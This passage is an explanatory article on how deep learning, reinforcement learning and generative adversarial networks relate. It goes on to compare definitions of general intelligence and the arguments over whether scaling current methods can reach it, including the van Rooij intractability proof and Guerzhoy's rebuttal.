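# Deep learning, deep reinforcement learning and generative adversarial networks: how they are connected and whether they lead to general intelligence

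## What the three methods are

Deep learning, deep reinforcement learning and generative adversarial networks (GANs) are methods of machine learning, in which a program gets its behaviour from data or experience instead of from rules written by a programmer. All three became widely known between 2012 and 2016. Researchers have argued ever since about whether these methods, alone or together, are enough to give a machine general intelligence, which roughly means competence across the range of tasks that people can do.

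Deep learning, reinforcement learning (RL) and generative adversarial networks (GANs) are different kinds of things, though they are often listed together as if they were rival techniques. Deep learning is a way to represent a function and fit it to data. RL is a kind of learning problem, and it is called "deep" when a neural network makes the choices. A GAN is a training objective, which specifies what the networks should get better at. A single system can therefore use all three, and some do.

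### Neural networks and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function to the sum, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. Without this last step, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The final layer gives the answer, such as a probability for each object that the photograph might show. "Deep" means that the network has many layers. In *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) attribute the method's strength to the layers' ability to learn descriptions of the data at several levels of abstraction. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024)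 traced the field's roots to the 1940s when it awarded that year's Nobel Prize in Physics to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton.

Training starts from an error function, or loss, which measures how far the output is from the right answer. The smallest possible network has one weight and no bend, so its output is the weight times the input. If the weight is 1, the input 2 and the target 6, the output is 2, which misses by 4, and the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to the weight, which is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The slope is negative, so increasing the weight slightly reduces the error. Gradient descent moves the weight in the direction opposite to the slope, by the size of the slope times a small number called the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 1.6 to 2.6, the output becomes 5.2 and the error falls to 0.64. A second step brings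 the weight to 2.92, close to the exact answer of 3, and the error to about 0.03. The steps have to be small because a large one can overshoot. With a step size of 0.3, the first step would have taken the weight to 5.8 and raised the error to about 31.

Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and the gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. LeCun and colleagues picture the error as a hilly landscape with very many dimensions, in which training moves downhill. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in a single backward pass, whereas nudging each weight in turn would take a separate run of the network for every weight. Suppose the network is a chain of two weights, 2 and then 0.5, with the same input of 2 and target of 6. The middle value is 4 and the output is 2.

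1. The slope of the error with respect to the output is 2 × (2 − 6) = −8.
2. For the last weight, multiply by the value that came into it: −8 × 4 = −32.
3. To get behind the last weight, multiply by that weight: −8 × 0.5 = −4.
4. For the earlier weight, multiply by the input: −4 × 2 = −8.

The calculation for each layer reuses the result from the layer after it, so the amount of computation stays modest even in a very deep network. Programmers also estimate the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset.

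In supervised learning, people usually supply the targets, for example by labelling each photograph with the object in it. In self-supervised learning, the targets come from the data itself. The program hides part of an example and the network predicts the hidden part. Language models learn this way from ordinary text, where the target is the next piece of text, so a large collection of web pages yields an enormous number of targets without any annotator. Jaeger and Geiger (2023) note in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a model like GPT-3 learns to write fluent text, but its training objective does not require helpful or honest answers.

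### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards instead of being given the right answers. At each step the agent is in some situation, called the state, and picks an action. Its surroundings, called the environment, then return a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for a little less than early ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives an example with a discount of 0.99, which means that a reward's value is multiplied by 0.99 for each step it takes to reach. A final reward of 1 then counts as 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and as 0.84 if it takes 17. With a discount of 0, only the immediate reward counts.

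A value function estimates the total future reward an agent can expect from a state, or from taking an action in that state. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes it as "a compressed description of long-term consequence". An agent with accurate values for its actions does not need to plan ahead, because it can take the action with the highest value.

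Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a deep network to produce such values for video games of the 1970s and 1980s. Their system, DQN (for deep Q-network), took in the last four screen images, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimated the future reward to expect from each joystick action. The reward was the change in the game score. Training relied on the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Suppose the network rates an action at 8, the action brings a reward of 1, the network rates the best next action at 10, and the discount is 0.9. The improved estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The squared error is 4, and gradient descent reduces it as before.

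The target of 10 came partly from the network itself, which makes training harder because such targets change whenever the weights do. In supervised learning, the targets are fixed. Mnih and colleagues dealt with this by computing the targets from an earlier set of weights. They also trained on random draws from a store of the last million frames, because consecutive frames are too similar to be good training data. One design, without adjustment for each game, beat all previous methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. Jaeger and Geiger list later systems that exceed human level on every game in the Atari benchmark.

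Besides the moving target, RL is harder than supervised learning because the agent's behaviour determines which data it gets. Jaeger and Geiger illustrate this with a network that learns to drive from recordings of expert drivers. The experts stay near the centre of the lane, so the recordings contain no examples of how to recover from a drift. When the network drifts slightly, it receives images unlike any in its training data, makes a larger mistake, and ends up off the road. If it collects its own data by driving, preferably in a simulator, it can practise recovery. But it also has to explore, in the simplest scheme by occasionally taking a random action. Where rewards are rare, random exploration can fail completely. An agent that moves at random against a grandmaster-level chess program loses every game, so every move looks equally bad. Self-play, in which the agent trains against copies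 or earlier versions of itself, avoids this because there is always a winner to learn from as well as a loser.

### Learning from a reward that has no slope

Gradient descent needs a slope that connects the error to the weights, and many of the things people want from a system don't provide a usable one. Jaeger and Geiger give the example of a computer program's running time, which anyone can measure but which depends on the hardware and has no formula to differentiate. Classification accuracy has a slightly different problem, because a tiny change to one weight almost always leaves a misclassified image misclassified. The slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere and doesn't show which way to adjust the weights.

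Value functions are one way round this, since the network that predicts the reward does have a slope. Policy-gradient methods take another, and adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. They rest on an identity:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\right]$$

Here θ is the weights of the policy network, π<sub>θ</sub>(a) is the probability the policy gives to action a, R is the reward, and 𝔼 is the average over the actions the policy picks. In words, the gradient of the expected reward is the expected value of the product of the reward and the gradient of the action's log-probability.

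The proof starts from the expected reward, which is a sum over actions of probability times reward. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient of the expected reward is the sum of each reward times the gradient of that action's probability. The gradient of a quantity's log is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity, so the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its log. Substituting this turns the sum into an average, over the policy's own actions, of the reward times the gradient of the log probability. One can estimate that average by letting the policy act and recording what happens. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) sets out the derivation and its conditions, chiefly that the probabilities change smoothly with the weights. Several fields use the estimator under different names. In RL it is usually called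 REINFORCE, a name that dates back to Williams in 1992.

For example, a policy might choose between action A, which brings a reward of 1, and action B, which brings a reward of 0. A single number x, the logit, sets the probability of A through the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), so a logit of 0 gives each action a probability of 50%. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the logit is then +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Multiplying each slope by its reward gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for A and 0 × (−0.5) = 0 for B. The agent picks each action half the time, so the average is 0.25. This is added to the logit with a step size of 1, moving upwards this time because the goal is to increase the reward. The probability of A rises to about 0.56, and after another step to about 0.62. The method uses only the value of the reward and never differentiates it, so the reward could come from a stopwatch,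 a referee or a human rater.

The gradient estimates are noisy. A single trial in this example gives either 0.5 or 0, never the true gradient of 0.25, so the agent may need a great many trials to average out the noise. The standard remedy is to subtract a constant, called the baseline, from every reward, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. With a baseline of 0.5, action A contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and action B contributes (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so every trial gives the true gradient. In real problems, a baseline doesn't remove all the noise. The baseline of 0.5 used here is the expected reward of a 50/50 policy, which is called the policy's value. Supplying such a baseline is one reason to train a value function alongside the policy. Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, describe systems that learn both at once, with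 the policy as the actor and the value function as the critic.

In a task with many steps, the identity applies to each action, with R replaced by the total reward that comes after that action. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) proves that rewards from before the action drop out. The action could not have affected them, so their contribution averages to zero.

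RL and supervised learning are more closely related than this may suggest. Jaeger and Geiger treated image classification as an RL problem that lasts one step, in which the image is the state, the ten possible labels are the actions, and the correct label brings a reward of 1. A network that learned to predict those rewards correctly classified 95.4% of the validation images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, compared with 95.1% for the same kind of network trained with the usual supervised loss. They do not claim that the method works everywhere, and warn that it can struggle when there are many more labels. They also show that the usual supervised loss follows from the policy-gradient view if the reward is accuracy. On this account, supervised learning is a special case of RL in which every episode lasts one step and the best action is already labeled.

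### Generative adversarial networks

A GAN is a pair of networks trained against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proposed it in *Generative Adversarial Nets* as a way to produce new samples that resemble a given dataset, such as pictures of faces. The generator turns random numbers into a sample, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. As *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains, the discriminator learns by ordinary supervised learning, with the labels "real" and "fake" assigned automatically according to each sample's source. The generator learns from the gradient that backpropagation carries back through the discriminator, rather than from a target picture. This gradient indicates how each pixel would have to change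 for the sample to pass as real. Pfau and Vinyals point out that no single error measures progress in such a system, because each network is trained to lower its own loss. Gradient descent can then cycle without converging, or collapse.

### Why they are not three rival families

Deep learning supplies a function with adjustable weights and a procedure for adjusting them, but it does not specify what the function is for. RL describes a situation in which an agent acts and receives rewards, and it does not require networks. When there are few states and actions, a lookup table can hold their values. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents DQN as the classical method with a network in place of the table and the same kind of learning target. The GAN objective does not strictly depend on deep networks either. Goodfellow and colleagues prove their main theoretical result for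 arbitrary functions and treat networks as the practical case.

| System | Deep network | Learns from reward | Adversarial objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (sorts photographs) | yes | no | no |
| Q-learning with a lookup table | no | yes | no |
| DQN (plays Atari games) | yes | yes | no |
| GAN that makes pictures | yes | no | yes |
| Generative adversarial imitation learning | yes | yes | yes |

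The method in the last row trains an agent to imitate an expert. A discriminator learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and its output serves as the agent's reward.

Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, sorts modern systems by use into game players, image generators and assistants built on language models, though he calls the sorting arbitrary. He correctly observes that nearly all the recent ones run on deep networks. His statement that language models use the generative models of Goodfellow and colleagues is loose at best. Language models generate text, but the first stage of their training has a fixed target, the next piece of text, and no discriminator.

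The distinction matters for general intelligence because the methods could fail for different reasons. If deep networks cannot represent some ability, or gradient descent cannot find it, then no choice of reward will produce it in a system made of them. A network may also be able to learn an ability but never do so because its objective doesn't require it. An argument that deep learning is enough therefore needs different premises from an argument that reward is enough, and faces different objections.

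### How the names came together

Researchers had combined neural networks with RL before the 2010s. Mnih and colleagues cite TD-Gammon, a program that used a small network and self-play to reach a superhuman level at backgammon about twenty years before their paper. Attempts to repeat this success in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case.

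Deep learning changed their minds. In 2012 AlexNet, a University of Toronto network with 60 million weights, won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *An Introductory Review of Deep Learning for Prediction Models With Big Data* dates the revival of image-recognition networks to that victory. The first DQN paper came a year later, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), and a fuller account followed in 2015. GANs appeared in 2014, and Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, called them "the coolest idea in machine learning in the last 20 years". In 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that combined deep networks with a search through possible moves, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Within about four years, deep networks had produced striking results from labels, rewards and a contest between networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a survey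 of the field, included a section on GANs.

The most capable general systems of 2026 are language models built on the transformer, a network design from 2017. A transformer calculates from the text itself how much each piece should draw on the others. Transformers are still deep learning, and developers now train them first with self-supervision and then with RL. In image generation, GANs have lost the lead to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture is left. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that its developers have mixed into real pictures, so it has a fixed target and doesn't need an opponent.

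## What general intelligence means, and what it is for a method to lead to it

Whether deep learning or RL can produce general intelligence depends partly on what the term means, and researchers disagree about that. Some define it by the reward an agent could collect in any environment, some by how fast it learns, some by how it compares with people at various tasks, and some by a list of mental abilities. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

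### Reward in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from experts' informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote this as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula adds up the agent's expected reward over all the environments in E, giving each a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight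 of about one in a million, so a perfect result in the second adds only about a thousandth as much to the score as a perfect result in the first.

This has the form of an RL problem, in which V is the agent's value function and the cap on total reward replaces the discount. The most intelligent agent is by definition the one whose policy maximises expected reward, averaged over environments with these weights. Legg and Hutter chose this framework because a tester can't explain a task to a rat, or to an unfamiliar machine, but can reward it for doing the right thing. They also argue that almost any game, puzzle or problem fits the framework. Anyone who accepts the definition therefore accepts that intelligence consists in collecting reward. That doesn't imply that today's RL algorithms will produce much intelligence, because the formula sets no conditions on how the agent works inside.

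The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people would continue with 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Agents that assume the simpler rule score higher under the formula. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection is serious because different weights could rank the same agents in a different order.

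No program can compute K exactly, so nobody can calculate a system's true score. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a usable test hard to build.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) warns that, with enough practice data or built-in knowledge, developers can make a system very good at a task even if it cannot cope with anything else. Chollet therefore treats skill as only the output of intelligence, which he defines as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure takes into account what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the tasks differ from those it practised. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) simplifies this to the speed of learning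 a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required.

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after two million. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent on Chollet's account. It also scores higher on Legg and Hutter's formula, because it loses less reward while practising. However, a program whose developers had built in a winning strategy would get full credit under Legg and Hutter's formula but not under Chollet's account.

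Chollet also thinks that a measure of intelligence must be tied to a particular range of tasks, and that general AI should be compared with people who start from similar basic knowledge. His ARC-AGI puzzles put this into practice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all of it. A doctor's judgement after thirty years of practice also looks like intelligence, but Chollet's definition treats it as a product of intelligence rather than intelligence itself.

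### Performance compared with people

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems by depth and breadth. Depth is how well a system performs compared with people, on a scale from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (better than every human). Level 4, "Virtuoso", requires performance at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Breadth is either narrow or general, and a general system must also be able to learn new skills. The rating doesn't depend on how a system works or whether it is conscious. The system also doesn't have to be deployed, because legal or safety concerns could prevent that. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the framework placed models of GPT-4's class at level 1 when it appeared.

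These levels are easier to apply than a formula that nobody can compute, but the results depend heavily on which tasks count. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that breadth is a matter of degree, and propose five levels of generality. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Google researchers, builds on the levels with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

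### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a similar breakdown, with a score for each ability. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results, and its tests are adapted from ones that psychologists give to people. Each of the ten abilities contributes up to 10 percentage points, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI.

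| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

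The scores for each ability are more informative than the total. GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4 but none in storing long-term memories, which here means learning new information from recent experience and keeping it. A system without such memory could never learn its user's preferences or remember yesterday's meeting, yet it would score 90% if it had full marks on everything else. The equal weights were chosen to favour breadth, and they also make speed count as much as reasoning.

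The 57% score is for a model from 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues don't appear to have published an official score for a later model, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still takes its figures from their table.

### A Go champion and a helpless housekeeper

By all of these definitions, a system that beats everyone at Go and does nothing else has little or no general intelligence. Legg and Hutter discuss a similar case, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Its expected reward is very high in one complex environment, which has a tiny weight in their measure, and low nearly everywhere else. They rank it below a program that only keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, because the table helps a little in a great many environments. For Chollet, mastery of Go is a skill, and one skill is no evidence of efficient learning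 across a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues list AlphaGo and Deep Blue as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" in a table partly reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). By Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a Go program would score close to zero, since it can't read, listen or answer a question.

A harder case is a system that outperforms most people on written problems but cannot learn a household chore, such as loading a dishwasher. It matters whether the system only lacks hands or would be unable to learn the chore even with a good robot body.

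Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. A system would not score lower for lacking hands, but it would for being unable to retain a new procedure, because their tests of long-term memory include remembering a sequence of steps. Morris and colleagues count learning new skills as part of generality, so a failure to learn would matter to them too. The working definition of a World Economic Forum council on AGI covers only digital settings, so it excludes the dishwasher example.

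The system rates lower on Chollet's account if it fails because it can't learn the chore. People can learn it from a few demonstrations, and good exam results count for little if the system needed an enormous amount of text to achieve them. Legg and Hutter's formula gives the strangest result. Kitchens and written exams both take very long programs to describe, so their weight is minute and the system's results in either hardly affect its score. Most of the score comes from simple environments, such as a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads.

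Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, includes a physical task in his definition, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes. He asks for intelligence "with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", and for a single system that can pass at least three of five tasks. In one of them, proposed by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar home. A system could fail this task and still qualify by passing three of the other four. Marcus also co-authored Hendrycks's definition, which doesn't include a physical task.

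### LeCun's objection to the word "general"

Yann LeCun rejects the term AGI. In a podcast interview reported by The Decoder, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". He argued that people use it to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". In a later paper, summarised in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, LeCun and his co-authors argue that evolution specialised human intelligence, and that it seems general to people because they cannot see their own blind spots.

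Legg and Hutter had made a similar point in 2007 but drew a different conclusion. They wrote that much of the brain processes information from the senses, and that a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms. They kept the idea of general intelligence but stopped using people as its standard. Chollet, by contrast, deliberately takes the human range of tasks as his scope.

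LeCun's objection is therefore mostly to the name. The term "general intelligence" is coherent if "general" means competence across what people can do, even if that is only a small part of what is possible. LeCun still talks about human-level intelligence and what it would take to reach it.

### Four claims behind "leads to"

The claim that today's methods lead to general intelligence can mean that they are enough with more scale, or that they are enough if arranged differently. Some critics think the methods are necessary but that something of a different kind is also needed, while others call them a dead end.

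Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, comes closest to saying that taking current methods further will be enough. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported that Amodei predicted at the World Economic Forum's January 2026 meeting that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. He was a little more cautious in a joint session with Hassabis. According to the Forum's transcript, he thought models might be six to twelve months away from doing most, or maybe all, of what software engineers do.

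Besides relying on scale, he expects models that are good at coding and AI research to help build their successors, speeding up each generation. Chip manufacturing and training time limit how fast this can go, but he found it hard to see how the process could take longer than a few years. A system that falls short of general intelligence could still help invent the method that achieves it, so today's methods could lead to AGI without being sufficient for it.

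Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance by the end of the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's. He thought there might be "one or two missing ingredients". In another talk at Davos, Kahn reports, he named the gaps as learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Present methods might close these gaps if arranged differently, for example in networks that keep learning after training, or a different kind of method might be needed. At Google's I/O conference later in 2026, he said that AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder.

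Hassabis and Amodei disagree partly about the target. Hassabis's AGI must have all human cognitive capabilities, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. They also disagree about evidence and speed. Hassabis argued that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a program can check the answers, while a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment, and coming up with the right question is harder still. He also thought nobody had shown that the loop Amodei described could run without a person. If he is right, rapid progress in software is weak evidence of how fast the rest of science will advance.

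Marcus has long argued that deep learning is only part of the answer. In an older talk, summarised in O'Reilly's *AI needs a training reboot*, he described the successes in recognising objects and speech and in playing board games as solutions to one kind of problem. "Intelligence is many kinds of problems," he said, and open-ended ones might need other paradigms. However, there is no sharp line between arranging deep learning in a new way and adding something new to it. AlphaGo combined deep networks with search, a much older technique, and could be seen either as a good arrangement of deep learning or as proof that deep learning was not enough on its own.

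LeCun makes the strongest negative claim, but only about language models. "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs", he said at Davos. He pointed out that systems can pass the bar exam and write code, yet there are no domestic robots. He thinks the fundamental gap is that these systems lack a world model to predict the consequences of their actions. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, hopes to train such models on video, which is still deep learning. People who cite him against deep learning as a whole therefore misread him, since he regards language models as a dead end but deep learning in another arrangement as sufficient, or at least necessary.

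### What researchers told the AAAI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed researchers for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* and asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. Teun van der Weij reports that 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey received 475 responses. About 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

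That is strong evidence of doubt about scale, at least among the academics who made up most of the sample. It is weak evidence about the other claims, because Hassabis, who expects to need one or two breakthroughs, and LeCun, who wants to replace language models altogether, could both have answered "unlikely". The 76% may also be based on well under 475 people, because respondents could choose their topics. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, which studies agents with a physical body. The "current" approaches were those of early 2025 at the latest.

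Answers to the reasoning questions give a better idea of what the doubters thought was missing. The survey asked for the minimum share of symbolic techniques, an older kind of AI that works with explicit rules and logic, that human-level reasoning would require. Of the roughly 260 people who took that part, 61.8% said half or more and 38.2% said a quarter or less. Most therefore expected neural networks to need a large contribution from symbolic techniques.

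## Deep learning: the argument that scale is enough

The researchers who told the AAAI that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI were rejecting the conclusion of an argument with four premises:

1. A large enough network can represent whatever function general intelligence requires.
2. Gradient descent can find the weights for that function.
3. A network cannot predict a large and varied body of data well without acquiring general abilities.
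4. Developers can obtain enough data and computing power to get there.

The argument fails if any of these four premises is false. In public debate, people often offer evidence for one as if it supported them all.

### How scale became a strategy

The best-known statement of this idea is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL. Sutton argued that over about seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power, above all search and learning, had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on what people knew about a problem. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

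Go fits the pattern well. According to Sublime, AlphaGo started from 30 million moves in 160,000 human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and after 40 days and roughly 200 million games against itself, no person or earlier program could compete with it. StarCraft II, a video game in which players command armies in real time, fits less well. It has too many possible games to explore from scratch, so DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the basics from recordings of human games before turning to self-play. Sutton's lesson is about which kinds of research succeed in the long run, and it doesn't imply that the networks of any particular year only need to be bigger.

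DeepMind's 2022 model Gato encouraged that stronger claim. It was a single transformer that performed 604 tasks with one set of weights. The tasks included playing Atari games, captioning images, holding conversations and stacking blocks with a real robot arm, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. DeepMind turned text, images, button presses and joint movements into the same kind of sequence, which the network learned to continue. Gato was mediocre at many of the tasks, but Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

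Gato had learned largely by imitating recordings of other agents, many of them specialists in one task. It showed that one network can hold many skills, which gives some support to the first premise, but it was much weaker evidence that a larger version would learn skills nobody had recorded. The most capable general systems since then have been language models.

### Whether a network can represent the function

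The usual support for the first premise is the universal approximation theorem. Mathematicians proved its first versions in 1989. For any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs and any margin of error, however small, there is a network with a single hidden layer whose output stays within that margin of the function over the whole range.

A unit that replaces negative values with zero has a graph with one bend, so a sum of such units is a line with many bends. Ten straight pieces joined end to end, which take about ten units, approximate the square of a number between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.0025. With a hundred pieces, the error is at most 0.000025. The same method can closely approximate any continuous curve if there are enough pieces.

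The theorem doesn't limit how many units this takes. Dividing each input into ten intervals gives 100 cells for two inputs and 10<sup>100</sup> for a hundred inputs, and even a small photograph has thousands of pixels. A network that had to treat every cell separately would never fit in a computer. Real networks need far fewer units because the functions people care about have a lot of structure, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. The theorem also provides no method for finding the weights and doesn't constrain what the network does on inputs outside the range.

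The argument also assumes that there is a function to approximate. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) deny that there is one for intelligence. They hold that people are complex systems and that we cannot create a model that captures their behaviour, with or without a computer. Part of their case concerns non-ergodic environments, where, roughly, one cannot infer the statistics of what comes next from even a very long record of the past. They also reject an appeal to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, according to which a universal computer can simulate any physical process, and therefore a brain.

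Landgrebe and Smith are right that the approximation theorem cannot settle whether AGI is possible. But the unpredictability of the world is not enough to show that AGI is mathematically impossible, as they conclude. People act competently in the same environments without an accurate model of them, and none of the definitions of general intelligence above requires a machine to reproduce what a particular person would do. The simulation principle has a different weakness as an argument for scale, because a simulation that is possible in principle might still need more time or memory than anyone will ever have.

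### Whether gradient descent can find it

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thinking is a form of computation, and so that the right program exists, but they claim to prove that learning it from examples is intractable. If the proof is correct, it rules out every learning method, including gradient descent and methods nobody has invented yet.

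They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any method. Each example in the data pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer's task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program below a certain length that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. If three out of ten possible actions would be human-like in every situation, random choice succeeds 30% of the time, and the program has to beat 30% by some margin. The margin can shrink as the situations become more complex, for instance in inverse proportion to the square of their length in bits, but it cannot shrink exponentially. The engineer doesn't have to succeed every time, and the probability of success can also shrink with complexity, as long as it doesn't shrink exponentially.

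The proof connects this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, a source produces strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short and fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the problem is to tell which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so far apart. On an assumption that most computer scientists accept, the time needed to solve the problem therefore grows faster than any fixed power of its size.

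The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance source and feed it to the method, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples from the source.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. Even if each run had only a 1% chance of success, the chance that 500 runs would all fail is below 1%.
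5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly none.

Each step is fast, so the whole procedure would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution. The method assumed in step 1 therefore cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the near future is a "decoy", which may look human-like in casual tests but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because if engineers could quickly learn and assemble the parts, they would have a fast way to learn the whole, which the argument rules out.

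Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in step 2. A method for learning human behaviour has to work on records of human behaviour, but the proof assumes that it will also work on strings and labels from any source that a computer can sample in a reasonable time. Such data may look nothing like human behaviour. The labels could come from a cryptographic hash function, for example, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover the pattern from examples. The proof therefore establishes only that no fast method can learn every pattern such sources can produce, and computer scientists have known something close to that since the 1980s.

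Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks computers can already do. The proof does not depend on the data coming from people, so one could replace "human-like behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet photographs" and prove that learning those is intractable too. AlexNet learned to label those photographs well in 2012. The same substitution would make it intractable to learn to tell bright images from dark ones, which a program can do by averaging the pixels.

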